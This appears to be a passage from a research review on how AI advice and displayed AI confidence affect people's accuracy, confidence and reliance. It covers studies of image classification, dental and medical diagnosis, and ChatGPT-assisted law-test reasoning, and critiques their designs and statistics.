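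Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, ran a similar task in two stages with 135 people to see how they changed their answers. Participants switched more often on noisier pictures and less often when they had been confident in their first answer. Noise may have made them more willing to take advice. It may also have made them misidentify more pictures, in which case the AI's answer would have differed from theirs more often, giving them more occasions to switch even if they responded to each disagreement as before.

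The 2023 experiment also compared showing the AI's confidence with showing only its answer. For a given level of noise, showing confidence lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23% with the least accurate AI and raised them by 14% with the most accurate. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the least accurate AI's confidence misled people because it was also the worst calibrated. They couldn't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy, because the two varied together across their three AIs.

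*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports changes in both accuracy and confidence for easy and hard cases. In this small study, 31 medical geneticists tried to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of children's faces, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Two clinicians had divided the faces into nine with obvious features and nine with subtle ones. Some participants saw only the AI's probabilities, and others also saw which parts of the face had influenced the prediction.

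| Group | Faces | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence, on a scale from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | Easy | +13.6 points | +0.30 |
| Probabilities only | Hard | −2.3 points | +0.05 |
| With explanations | Easy | +14.4 points | +0.42 |
| With explanations | Hard | −8.3 points | +0.02 |

On average, AI advice made geneticists more confident on easy faces, where it helped them, and hardly more confident on hard faces, where it didn't. The wider gap in confidence was appropriate because the gap in accuracy widened too. But when the advice came with explanations, accuracy on hard faces fell by 8 points while average confidence did not fall. These averages also cover only 31 people and 18 faces, and participants varied widely.

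In another experiment, confidence fell more than accuracy in scenarios with time pressure. Mizrak and colleagues had 780 employees solve workplace problems with AI advice. Confidence averaged 56.9% in the scenarios with time pressure, compared with 61.5% across all scenarios, while accuracy was 46.0% and 47.5%. Employees may have lowered their confidence because time pressure is an obvious source of difficulty. But these scenarios also differed from the others in their problems and advice, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pressure.

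### What the reliance experiments add

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied difficulty and over-reliance in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, but did not record confidence. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or professor. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most.

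The researchers had planned to ask how hard each decision felt, but in tests people's ratings drifted as they met easier or harder biographies, and the question distracted them. So they measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when working without the AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) / 0.8

Difficulty is 0 if everyone picks the same profession, 0.5 if 60% agree, and 1 if people's answers are spread evenly over all five. The score doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is right, so a biography counts as easy even if everyone picks the same wrong profession.

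Zhang and colleagues analysed 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong. People accepted the wrong answer more often as difficulty rose. With highlights, they accepted it less often on easy biographies but slightly more often on hard ones. The researchers think people can use an explanation such as highlights to catch a mistake only when they already have a good idea of the answer.

The evidence for this is moderate. The difference between easy and hard biographies was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). The increase in agreement between answers given without the AI and answers given with it did not differ significantly between the two groups at any level of difficulty. Confidence ratings would have tested the explanation more directly. If it is right, highlights should make people less confident in a wrong AI answer on easy biographies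 and have little effect on their confidence on hard ones.

In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) varied two kinds of difficulty, complexity and uncertainty, and also didn't record confidence. They put 256 people into pairs and asked each pair to choose the best of ten travel routes, three times. To vary complexity, they gave some pairs four factors to consider and others eight. To vary uncertainty, they showed some pairs exact values for things like traffic and weather, and showed others ranges or probabilities. Participants first chose alone, then discussed their choices, received the AI's advice and agreed on a final answer.

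| Condition | Individuals' first accuracy | Pairs' final accuracy | Pairs' agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 76% | 79% | 56% |
| High complexity | 55% | 62% | 51% |
| Low uncertainty | 87% | 91% | 65% |
| High uncertainty | 45% | 51% | 43% |

Agreement with the AI fell as tasks became more uncertain, apparently the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result, but this drop is not good evidence of distrust. The AI gave wrong advice in a third of tasks in every condition, so a pair that ignored it and always found the best route would agree with it 67% of the time, close to the 65% under low uncertainty. Pairs who made more mistakes would match its correct answers less often, whatever they thought of it. The improvement between first and final answers doesn't isolate the AI's contribution either, because the partners talked to each other in between.

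### Why difficulty and AI error move together

Cases that are hard for people can also be hard for an AI. Noise that hides a bicycle from a person can hide it from an AI too, and a face with subtle features may lack the cues that both would use. As cases get harder, the AI may therefore make more errors and state less confidence, while users also become less sure on their own. If users' final confidence falls, the cause may be the difficulty itself, the AI's lower stated confidence, or its disagreement with them, and some of any loss in their accuracy may come from bad advice.

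In the study of geneticists, the apparent effect of subtle features could be entirely an effect of wrong advice. The AI was right on 12 faces and wrong on six. In the group that saw only probabilities, accuracy rose by 19.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.3 when it was wrong. If five of the six errors fell on hard faces and difficulty made no other difference, accuracy would rise by 14.5 points on easy faces and fall by 3.4 on hard ones, close to the actual changes of +13.6 and −2.3. Sümer and colleagues note that difficulty may affect the AI as well as the geneticists.

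In the first noisy-picture experiment, the AI did much worse than its users on the pictures where they had low confidence. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues interpret this as meaning that people and the AI had difficulty with the same pictures. They may be right, but participants rated their confidence after seeing the AI's predictions. An uncertain or implausible prediction can lower users' confidence, so low ratings will identify pictures where the AI did badly even if those pictures weren't especially hard for people. Collecting the ratings before showing the predictions would avoid this problem.

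However, an AI's confidence doesn't always fall when its accuracy does. In the genetics study, the AI gave 89.5% probability to the wrong syndrome for a face that one expert called rather difficult. A user who took that certainty as a sign of an easy case would be misled. People do seem to expect difficulty to affect other agents too. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, the difficulty of a trial predicted how much confidence people attributed to another agent in all six experiments that tested this.

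Holding the AI's accuracy constant removes only part of the confounding. Consider a question with two answers, where the user and the AI make independent errors:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases, AI also worse | Hard cases, AI unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right alone | 90% | 65% | 65% |
| AI right | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| User and AI disagree | 14% | 44% | 37% |

Users disagree with the AI more than twice as often on hard cases, even when the AI is just as accurate on them, because the users themselves are wrong more often. Agreement and disagreement affect confidence differently, so average final confidence can change with difficulty even if difficulty doesn't change how users respond to either one.

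### A design that separates them

A full comparison needs cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong at each level of difficulty, and existing experiments each cover only part of this. Zhang and colleagues varied difficulty but kept the AI wrong throughout. *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* (Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues, 2025) reports how confident 199 people were in their judgments of moving dots, with advice from animated faces rather than an AI. The advice was right on all easy trials and on 78% of hard ones. Participants were more confident when their answer matched the advice, but because the advice was never wrong on easy trials, the experiment can't show whether bad advice affects confidence differently when the answer is obvious.

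*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 89 people judged the direction of moving dots at three levels of difficulty, with advice from seven artificial advisers. The researchers based most of the advisers on each participant's own record. For example, one adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was equally accurate but 20 points more confident. Two others matched the participant's average accuracy and confidence, but one was usually more confident when right, and the other's confidence was unrelated to correctness. Participants rated their confidence before receiving advice but not after their final decision, so the study did not measure how each kind of advice affected their confidence.

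An experiment that combines these methods could work as follows:

1. **Grade the cases without AI.** One group answers them alone, and the researchers sort them by error rate. A different group takes part in the main experiment.
2. **Fix the AI's accuracy.** With 48 easy and 48 hard cases, the AI gives the right answer to 36 of each.
3. **Vary the AI's confidence separately.** It states high confidence in half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, at both levels of difficulty.
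4. **Rotate the advice.** Each case comes with right advice for some participants and wrong advice for others, and with high or low confidence, so that a particularly deceptive case can't distort one condition.
5. **Ask for probabilities before and after the advice.** A comparison group answers twice without any advice, which shows how much confidence changes on a second look.

Researchers could compare easy and hard cases matched on whether the user's first answer was correct and what kind of advice the AI gave. Otherwise, they could mistake the higher rate of disagreement on hard cases for a change in how users respond. They could also compare how many percentage points final confidence and final accuracy fall overall from easy to hard cases.

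Each participant would see only six cases in each of the smallest conditions, where the AI is wrong at a given confidence level. That is too few to score individuals, but 200 participants would make 1,200 decisions in each condition. The AI's stated confidence would also not indicate whether it is right, so participants who saw the correct answers might learn to ignore it. Researchers could withhold the answers until the end, or add a second AI whose confidence tracks its correctness, as *Beyond Accuracy* did for dot displays.

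Such an experiment would show what lowers users' confidence on hard cases, but it wouldn't predict how confident they would be with an actual product, which may well make most of its errors on those cases. To predict that, researchers need to study users working with the real AI on a representative set of cases, and to know the AI's accuracy and stated confidence at each level of difficulty.

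## Studies that compare novices with experts

Researchers who test AI tools in medicine often recruit people at several stages of training, such as students, general practitioners and specialists. Experts might be more confident than novices, their confidence might better indicate when they are right, and AI advice might change it less. Any of these differences can exist without the others. For example, a specialist may be surer than a student about every case without being right more often, and a specialist whose confidence never changes may be ignoring good advice.

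### The missing second reading

Clinicians in these studies usually read a set of cases alone and then, often weeks later, read the same cases again with AI. The AI may not account for all of the difference between the two readings, because people may feel surer the second time they read a case even without it. Few studies control for this by including a group that does both readings alone.

When residents reread mammograms with AI, they changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings and the BI-RADS category in 9.7%. Of the 429 changes in confidence, 372 were increases. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with the specialists' category rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. Residents did, however, recognise 82% of the breasts that specialists considered suspicious, up from 72%. Cîrlig and colleagues warn that their design can't separate the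 AI's effect from the effects of rereading, of learning between the two readings, or of seeing one's own first answer again.

A four-week gap makes the cases harder to remember, but it also gives trainees time to improve. A resident who started with three months of breast imaging gains a third more experience from another month of practice.

Reading a case a second time may raise confidence even without AI. This is a particular problem for comparisons between novices and experts, because the effect may differ between the two groups. Suppose a second reading without AI would raise average confidence by 0.5 points for novices and 0.1 for experts, while a second reading with AI raises it by 0.6 and 0.2. The AI added only 0.1 points in each group, but a study that measured only the second reading with AI would make its effect look three times as large for novices.

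The most direct solution is to have a comparison group at each level of experience read everything twice without AI. Researchers can also have half the participants start with AI, so that practice affects both conditions about equally, or avoid repetition by giving AI to only one group. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes an experiment of this last kind, in which people identified skin problems from photos. Those randomly assigned to an AI tool were more confident and more accurate (22.8% against 7.9%) than those assigned to a web search. Repetition can't explain the difference in confidence, although the AI users were still wrong more than three quarters of the time.

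### A full example: tooth decay on X-rays

Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, used the two-reading design with six final-year dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists, all connected with the same dental school in Amsterdam. Each of the 18 observers examined 25 X-rays showing 369 tooth surfaces that face a neighbouring tooth, where early decay is easy to miss.

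Observers recorded whether each surface was sound or how deep the decay had gone, on a scale from 0 to 3, and rated how sure they were from 0 ("not at all sure") to 4 ("definitely sure"). At least four weeks later, they repeated the task with a commercial AI program that marked suspected decay on the image. Three other dental radiologists had agreed on the reference answers, in which 217 surfaces were sound and 152 had decay, most of it still in the enamel.

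The program almost never marked a sound surface as decayed, but it found only 55% of the decayed ones. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of decayed surfaces found, and specificity is the share of sound surfaces recognised as sound. The last two columns show the approximate number of errors each observer made, calculated from these rates.

| Group | Sensitivity, alone → with AI | Specificity, alone → with AI | Decayed surfaces missed | False alarms |
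|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 62 → 61 | 11 → 7 |
| General dentists | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.92 → 0.97 | 43 → 55 | 17 → 7 |
| Radiologists | 0.78 → 0.70 | 0.91 → 0.94 | 33 → 46 | 20 → 13 |
| AI alone | 0.55 | 0.99 | 68 | 2 |

Dentists and radiologists became more like the program, raising fewer false alarms and missing more decay. This was a poor trade for the radiologists, who each missed about a dozen more decayed surfaces and avoided only about six false alarms. Practice probably doesn't explain the change, because it wouldn't normally make specialists miss more decay.

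Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues also scored how close each answer came to the reference stage. Students improved (odds ratio 1.21, p = 0.04), while the changes for dentists (1.10) and radiologists (0.87) were not statistically significant. Because a significant result in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, the odds ratios need to be compared directly. A rough comparison of students with radiologists gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the program probably affected those two groups differently.

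Without the program, all three groups were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, whichever stage they had chosen. With the program, confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank among students and general dentists, so their confidence became a worse guide to which answers needed a second look. The difference remained clearer among radiologists than in the other two groups.

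The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak. The researchers base it on graphs of average confidence and don't report a test of whether the gap narrowed more in some groups than in others. With six people per group, one or two unusual observers could produce such a pattern. The scale may also have helped narrow the gap. If students were already close to 4 when they were right, their confidence had more room to rise when they were wrong, and the gap would shrink even if everyone had become surer by the same amount. There was no second reading without AI, so some of the general rise in confidence may come from repetition.

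The radiologists' results show that confidence can still separate right answers from wrong ones when the answers get worse. Their answers probably got worse because of how they interpreted surfaces that the program left unmarked. It left about 283 of the 369 surfaces unmarked, and 68 of those, or 24%, had decay, so the absence of a mark was only modest evidence that a surface was sound. For example, assuming independent errors, a radiologist who was 70% sure of seeing decay should have dropped to about 51% when no mark appeared, and so should still have narrowly favored decay. The absence of a mark should have counted for even less on faint decay, which the program was especially likely to miss. The display didn't show how certain the program was about any surface, so it didn't help observers judge how much weight to give a missing mark.

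The loss of sensitivity was measured against the panel's answers, some of which may have been wrong. Two of the radiologists being tested had more years of experience than some panel members. If the panel marked decay where there was none, some of the apparent misses would be correct. The finding that observers moved towards the program's answers is less affected, because it doesn't depend on who was right.

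### Are experts more confident?

In most of these studies, experts are more confident than novices, usually by more than their accuracy would suggest. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 clinicians who had finished their medical training and 10 people who hadn't. Each read four different real case histories and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the histories, an AI tool highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a conclusion.

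The researchers scored confidence as 0 ("not confident"), 1 ("confident") or 2 ("very confident"). Trained clinicians averaged 1.48 and trainees 0.92, but their accuracy was almost the same, at 64% and 60%. The reported p-value for the difference in confidence (p < .001) is too low, because the analysis treats the 84 decisions as if each came from a different person. If each person's four ratings carried no more information than one, the p-value would be about 0.05.

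*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* covers 259 Swedish doctors and medical students. They diagnosed 21 photos of children's eardrums as normal, acutely infected or containing fluid, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Without AI support, doctors with at least eleven years of practice were right 69% of the time, those with up to five years 61%, and students 64%.

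One table of the groups' confidence shows the same order, with 4.2 for the most experienced doctors, 4.0 for students and 3.7 for the least experienced doctors. A second table in the paper, which splits the photos into two sets, implies averages of about 4.0 for the most experienced doctors, 3.9 for the least experienced and 3.7 for students. The most experienced doctors rank highest in both tables, but students rank above the least experienced doctors only in the first.

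These doctors were also more accurate, so their extra confidence had some basis. In the melanoma study, doctors with the most practice felt confident more than twice as often as beginners but were hardly more accurate. The Swedish researchers note that years of clinical work may not reflect how much practice doctors have had assessing eardrums.

Self-rated expertise is no better a measure, since people who rate their expertise highly may also rate their confidence highly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an AI's explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with its answer alone to 82.7%, but 20 of them did worse. How much they gained was unrelated to how expert they considered themselves at examining skin with a magnifier. This result concerns accuracy, not confidence, but it suggests that a hospital couldn't use self-ratings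 to decide which doctors should see explanations.

### Is their confidence a better guide?

These findings don't show that experts are better calibrated. For example, the verbal ratings in the autism study can't show whether the trained clinicians were overconfident or the trainees underconfident.

The eardrum study is a more useful test because the researchers invented the AI's advice and knew where it was wrong. Immediately after the first test, participants saw the same 21 photos in a new order, this time with a probability for each diagnosis. The highest probability was on the right diagnosis for 18 photos and on a wrong one for three. If participants' confidence tracked their accuracy, it should have fallen on those three.

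| Clinical experience | Accuracy on the three photos, alone → with wrong advice | Confidence, alone → with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% → 17% | 2.9 → 2.9 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% → 24% | 3.3 → 3.3 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% → 27% | 3.3 → 3.4 |
| 11 years or more | 56% → 36% | 3.3 → 3.2 |

Accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points in every group, and confidence hardly changed. The most experienced doctors remained the most accurate, but their accuracy fell as much as anyone's. The paper nevertheless states that wrong suggestions did not mislead them. Its evidence is an index of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, which was 0.9 for the most experienced doctors and 1.4 for students.

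The index roughly compares how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. A value below 1 means only that they kept it more often than they gave it up. The most experienced doctors scored 0.9, which means they still gave up about 47% of their right answers, compared with about 58% for students.

Before they saw any advice, participants were less confident about these three photos than about the other 18, averaging 3.2 compared with 4.0. They seem to have recognised that the three photos were difficult, but they didn't recognise that the advice had made their answers worse. On the other 18 photos, where the advice was right, accuracy rose from 67% to 83% and confidence from 4.0 to 4.3.

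Confidence didn't rise on the three photos where the advice was wrong. If seeing a photo twice always made people more confident, it should have risen on those too, which suggests that the advice caused at least some of the increase on the other 18. This isn't conclusive, because wrong advice often contradicts a person's first answer, and the resulting doubt could have cancelled out a rise from repetition.

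*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) seems to show that AI explanations make doctors' confidence more accurate and laypeople's less accurate. The study tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care doctors. Laypeople decided whether a photo showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Doctors had the much harder task of naming the skin disease, with up to three guesses. Both groups judged 12 photos and rated their confidence, and the AI was right about four times out of five.

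Participants saw one of four versions of the AI. All four gave a prediction, and three also explained it with a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a few sentences from a language model. When the AI was wrong, the language model's explanations weakened the link between laypeople's confidence and their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a news report from MIT, Zewe describes this result as laypeople being more confident in their wrong answers when they had a language model's help.

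Among the doctors, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the language model's explanations. Xu and colleagues describe the increase as better calibration. But their p-value for the second correlation, 0.010, fits a sample of about 26, and the doctors made far more decisions than that. The correlation therefore probably compares each doctor's average confidence with their average accuracy.

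If so, it shows that the more accurate doctors were also more confident. As with pooled scores, that doesn't mean any doctor was more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones. It also doesn't establish calibration, since every doctor could be 30 points too confident and the correlation could still be perfect.

The tooth-decay study is the only one of these studies that compares confidence in right and wrong answers at each level of experience, both with and without AI. Its results favour the experts, but they come from only six radiologists.

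### Does AI advice move experts' confidence less?

The results conflict. In the eardrum study, experience made no visible difference to the rise in average confidence, which was 0.3 points among students, 0.2 among the newest doctors and 0.3 in both of the more experienced groups.

In the autism study, trainees' confidence was 0.70 without the AI tool and 1.15 with it, while trained clinicians' confidence was 1.45 and 1.50. Trainees' confidence increased more, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The trained clinicians were also closer to the top of the scale, which left less room for an increase.

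Even the tool's overall effect on confidence is uncertain. Across both groups, confidence averaged 1.09 without the tool and 1.33 with it (p = .058). Leroy and colleagues call this difference significant in their discussion, although the p-value is above the usual cutoff of .05. In their results, they call it a "strong trend" and misprint the p-value as 0.58. The analysis doesn't account for each person making four decisions, so the true uncertainty may be larger. Accuracy was lower with the tool (57% against 67%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

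Experience had a clearer effect on whether people followed the tool's mistakes. When the tool was wrong, trainees were right in none of four decisions and trained clinicians in four of six. When it was right, trainees were right 69% of the time and trained clinicians 56%. The interaction between experience and the tool's correctness was significant (p = .031), but the comparison for wrong suggestions rests on ten decisions about two children. Average confidence was about the same whether the tool was right (1.31) or wrong (1.40).

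In one of those two histories, the researchers had forgotten to remove a sentence stating that the child had autism. The tool suggested that the child did not have autism, and only two of the six people who saw this suggestion made the right decision. Without the tool, three of six did. The groups were too small to measure the tool's effect, but the results show that people can miss decisive evidence in a long record with or without AI.

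In the skin study, laypeople's confidence rose by only 1.5% with AI. Doctors' confidence rose detectably only when the AI's prediction came with a heat map or a language model's explanation. The prediction alone raised the accuracy of doctors' first choice by about 26 points without a detectable rise in confidence. The language model's explanations raised confidence but came with the smallest gain in accuracy, about 18 points, though the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists were more confident when the AI explained its predictions. Expert users may therefore want reasons before they feel more confident, even when the prediction alone has already improved their decisions.

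Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist wrong advice better than laypeople do. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 15 to 21 percentage points, while doctors' accuracy barely fell. But without AI, doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy much. Laypeople chose between two answers and were right about 70% of the time without AI.

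The researchers also gave the doctors' cases to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they erred on every case that the AI got wrong, and found more of them among the students. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that resistance to bad advice grew with clinical experience.

The measure can't fully support that conclusion, because participants who lack skill can be counted as deferential. Each participant saw only two or three cases with wrong advice. Someone who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 70% to 80% chance of getting them all wrong and being counted as deferential. Students may have followed the AI more, or they may have known less about skin disease. Comparing each person's answers to the same photo before and after the advice would distinguish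 between these explanations.

### What four medical tasks measured

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four experiments, comparing doctors' judgements of each case before and after they saw the AI's advice.

| Task | Participants | Cases | Confidence recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 12 radiologists | 120 | Before and after advice, 1–6 |
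| Heart rhythms on ECGs | 21 medical professionals | 20 | No |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 7 orthopaedists | 12 | Before and after advice, 1–6 |
| Bowel disease on endoscopy videos | 274 specialists and trainees | Up to 90 | Before and after advice, 1–4 |

The reanalysis measured how advice changed people's decisions and whether those changes improved them. It did not measure calibration or compare how much experts' and novices' confidence changed, but it does show whether experts are harder to influence.

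In the ECG task, they were. Novices changed 25% of their answers after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and experts changed 6%. Part of that difference could arise because experts disagree with a fairly accurate AI less often. But the published ratios make it possible to look only at the cases where one side was right and the other wrong:

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | About 64% | About 23% |
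| Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | About 39% | About 13% |

Experts resisted bad advice much better, but they resisted good advice too. Since this AI was right 70% of the time, novices gained more from it. Their accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 3 for experts. (These conversions are rough, especially for wrong advice, which covered only six of the 20 ECGs.)

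The pattern seems similar but less consistent in the other tasks. Radiologists who had specialised further changed fewer answers about knee scans than other radiologists (4% versus 6% when shown only the AI's answer). On spinal X-rays, trainees changed their answers most often and the most specialised doctors least often.

Splitting people by confidence instead gave contradictory results. On the knee scans, radiologists with low average confidence changed 10% of their answers after seeing the AI's diagnosis, twice as many as those with high confidence. On the spinal X-rays, the more confident orthopaedists changed their answers more often, and the less confident ones usually changed them for the worse. But there were only seven orthopaedists, so each group had just three or four people.

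Campagner and colleagues also use changes in confidence to define "appropriate reliance". When the user and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the user becomes more confident. When both are wrong and the user doesn't correct the answer, it counts only if the user becomes less confident. The definition fits the theory, but a user who is right along with the AI and starts at the top of the scale can't become more confident, so the case counts against them. This may partly explain why the radiologists, who read 79% of knee scans correctly without the AI, had the lowest score of the four groups (0.28, compared with 0.46 to 0.52 on the other tasks).

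Experts can seem unaffected by advice even when their confidence starts below the top of the scale. In the earlier calculation, the AI's agreement raised an expert's confidence by only seven percentage points. On a six-point rating scale spread evenly from 50% to 100%, that is less than one step, so the rating may not change at all. Disagreement is a better test because it should lower the same expert's confidence by about two steps. To find out whether experts take too little notice of AI, researchers would need to compare confidence after agreement with confidence after disagreement at each level of experience, but none of these studies reports that comparison.

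## Trials of language-model assistance

Most of the clinical tools described so far return a mark, a grade or a probability. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes out an answer with reasons, and users can ask it follow-up questions. Its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones, so users can't easily tell from the text when to doubt it. In several trials, people working with a language model were more confident than their accuracy justified. The language model may not have been the cause, because people working without one can be just as overconfident.

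### Law-test problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. In the first of two studies, 246 people worked with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and estimated at the end how many they had got right. On average, they estimated 16.5 correct answers but got 13.0. In an earlier study, a norm group of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without help.

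The participants also answered several questions about expected scores before and after the test, and their answers suggest where the extra points came from.

| Question | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT's score on its own | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Own score without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 in the norm group |

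Working through 20 problems hardly changed what people thought of their own performance. They also overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four points, slightly more than they overestimated their own. (A few people must have entered impossible scores above 20 for ChatGPT, but the average was still around 18 in the parts of the sample with no sign of this.) 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, for instance by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who does that and believes ChatGPT gets 17 or 18 problems right will expect a similar score. Much of the error in people's estimates of their own scores may therefore come from trusting ChatGPT too much. With a newer model that did score 17 or 18, the same estimates would be about right.

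### The comparison with people who had no AI

The first study had no control group of its own, so Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 more people for a second study and split them into groups with and without ChatGPT.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 245 | 207 |
| Score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
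| Mean confidence when right | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Area under the curve for confidence | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People without AI overestimated themselves by just as much. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and self-estimates by 3.5, so users seem to have judged about correctly how much it helped, while still overestimating themselves as much as they would have without it. The title of Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, makes a causal claim that this comparison doesn't support. In the first study, the bias looked about twice as large with AI as in the norm group, but that group came from a different study with different participants.

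The researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI but only five from the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. The people left in the two groups may therefore differ in how much effort they made, which weakens the comparison.

ChatGPT users appear less overconfident than people without AI in their confidence ratings for single answers. If the ratings are read as percentages, ChatGPT users were about 85% confident and 67% accurate, a gap of 18 points. People without AI were about 75% confident and 49% accurate, a gap of 27 points. The hard–easy effect would produce this pattern, since ChatGPT made the test easier. Participants' estimates of their scores are a safer measure because they don't need to be converted to percentages.

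Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly in both groups, with areas under the ROC curve not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Fernandes and colleagues link this to people accepting ChatGPT's answers without reflection, but the group without AI did no better. The groups are large enough that the difference between their areas is uncertain by only about 0.02 either way, so a large loss of discrimination with AI is very unlikely. A small loss is still possible, because the area tends to rise with accuracy, and it was almost the same in both groups even though accuracy was 18 points higher with AI.

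### Pay for accuracy, and knowledge of AI

People in the first study had no incentive to judge themselves carefully. In the second, the researchers promised an extra £0.50 for estimates close to the true score, though they eventually paid it to everyone. ChatGPT users overestimated their scores by 3.8 points with this promise and by 3.5 points without it, so there is no sign that it helped. But this compares two separate studies, because both groups in the second received the promise, and £0.50 is a small reward for a task that took ChatGPT users about 52 minutes.

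Aalto University also highlights the result on AI literacy, quoting a researcher as saying that higher literacy "brings more overconfidence". The participants who used ChatGPT had rated their own knowledge of AI on a questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. This accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Claimed technical understanding had almost no relation to actual scores.

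In the second study, people who claimed more technical understanding had slightly poorer discrimination (correlation −0.21). In the first study, the correlation was −0.10, which could be chance.

Neither result shows that learning about AI makes people overconfident. People who give themselves high marks on a questionnaire may also give themselves high marks on a test, with or without AI. The researchers couldn't check this because they didn't collect questionnaire answers from the group without AI.

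The university's release suggests that people missed cues to their mistakes because most of them rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. Fernandes and colleagues counted 11,944 prompts in the first study, or 2.4 per person per problem, so at least some people prompted it repeatedly. The release also proposes that requiring several prompts might improve people's self-assessment. A randomized experiment could easily test this.

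### What happened to the Dunning–Kruger effect

In the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most, while the best performers are more accurate or even too modest. Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappeared with ChatGPT. Their evidence is a model of how people estimate their own scores:

estimated share correct = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

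Here skill is the person's true share of correct answers, converted to standard deviations on a bell curve, and Φ converts the result back to a share. When noise is 1, bias shifts everyone's estimate in the same direction. Higher noise also moves estimates towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate more and strong performers can underestimate. The fitted noise was 1.78 in the norm group and 1.01 with ChatGPT. In the second study it was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with AI.

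The practical meaning of these numbers is easier to see in the estimates that the fitted values imply for a weak and a strong performer:

| True share correct | Norm group, no AI | First study, ChatGPT | Second study, no AI | Second study, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 90% |

In the first comparison, ChatGPT seems to change self-assessment a lot, and strong performers go from underestimating themselves to overestimating themselves. In the second, which has the better control group, weak performers expect the same score with or without ChatGPT, while strong performers expect to score 5 points higher with it.

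The raw scores still show the usual pattern, in which lower scorers overestimate themselves more. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. ChatGPT had also compressed most scores into a narrow range, so the sample contained few very weak or strong performers. The two middle groups consisted of everyone who scored exactly 14 and everyone who scored exactly 15. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware without removing the underlying effect.

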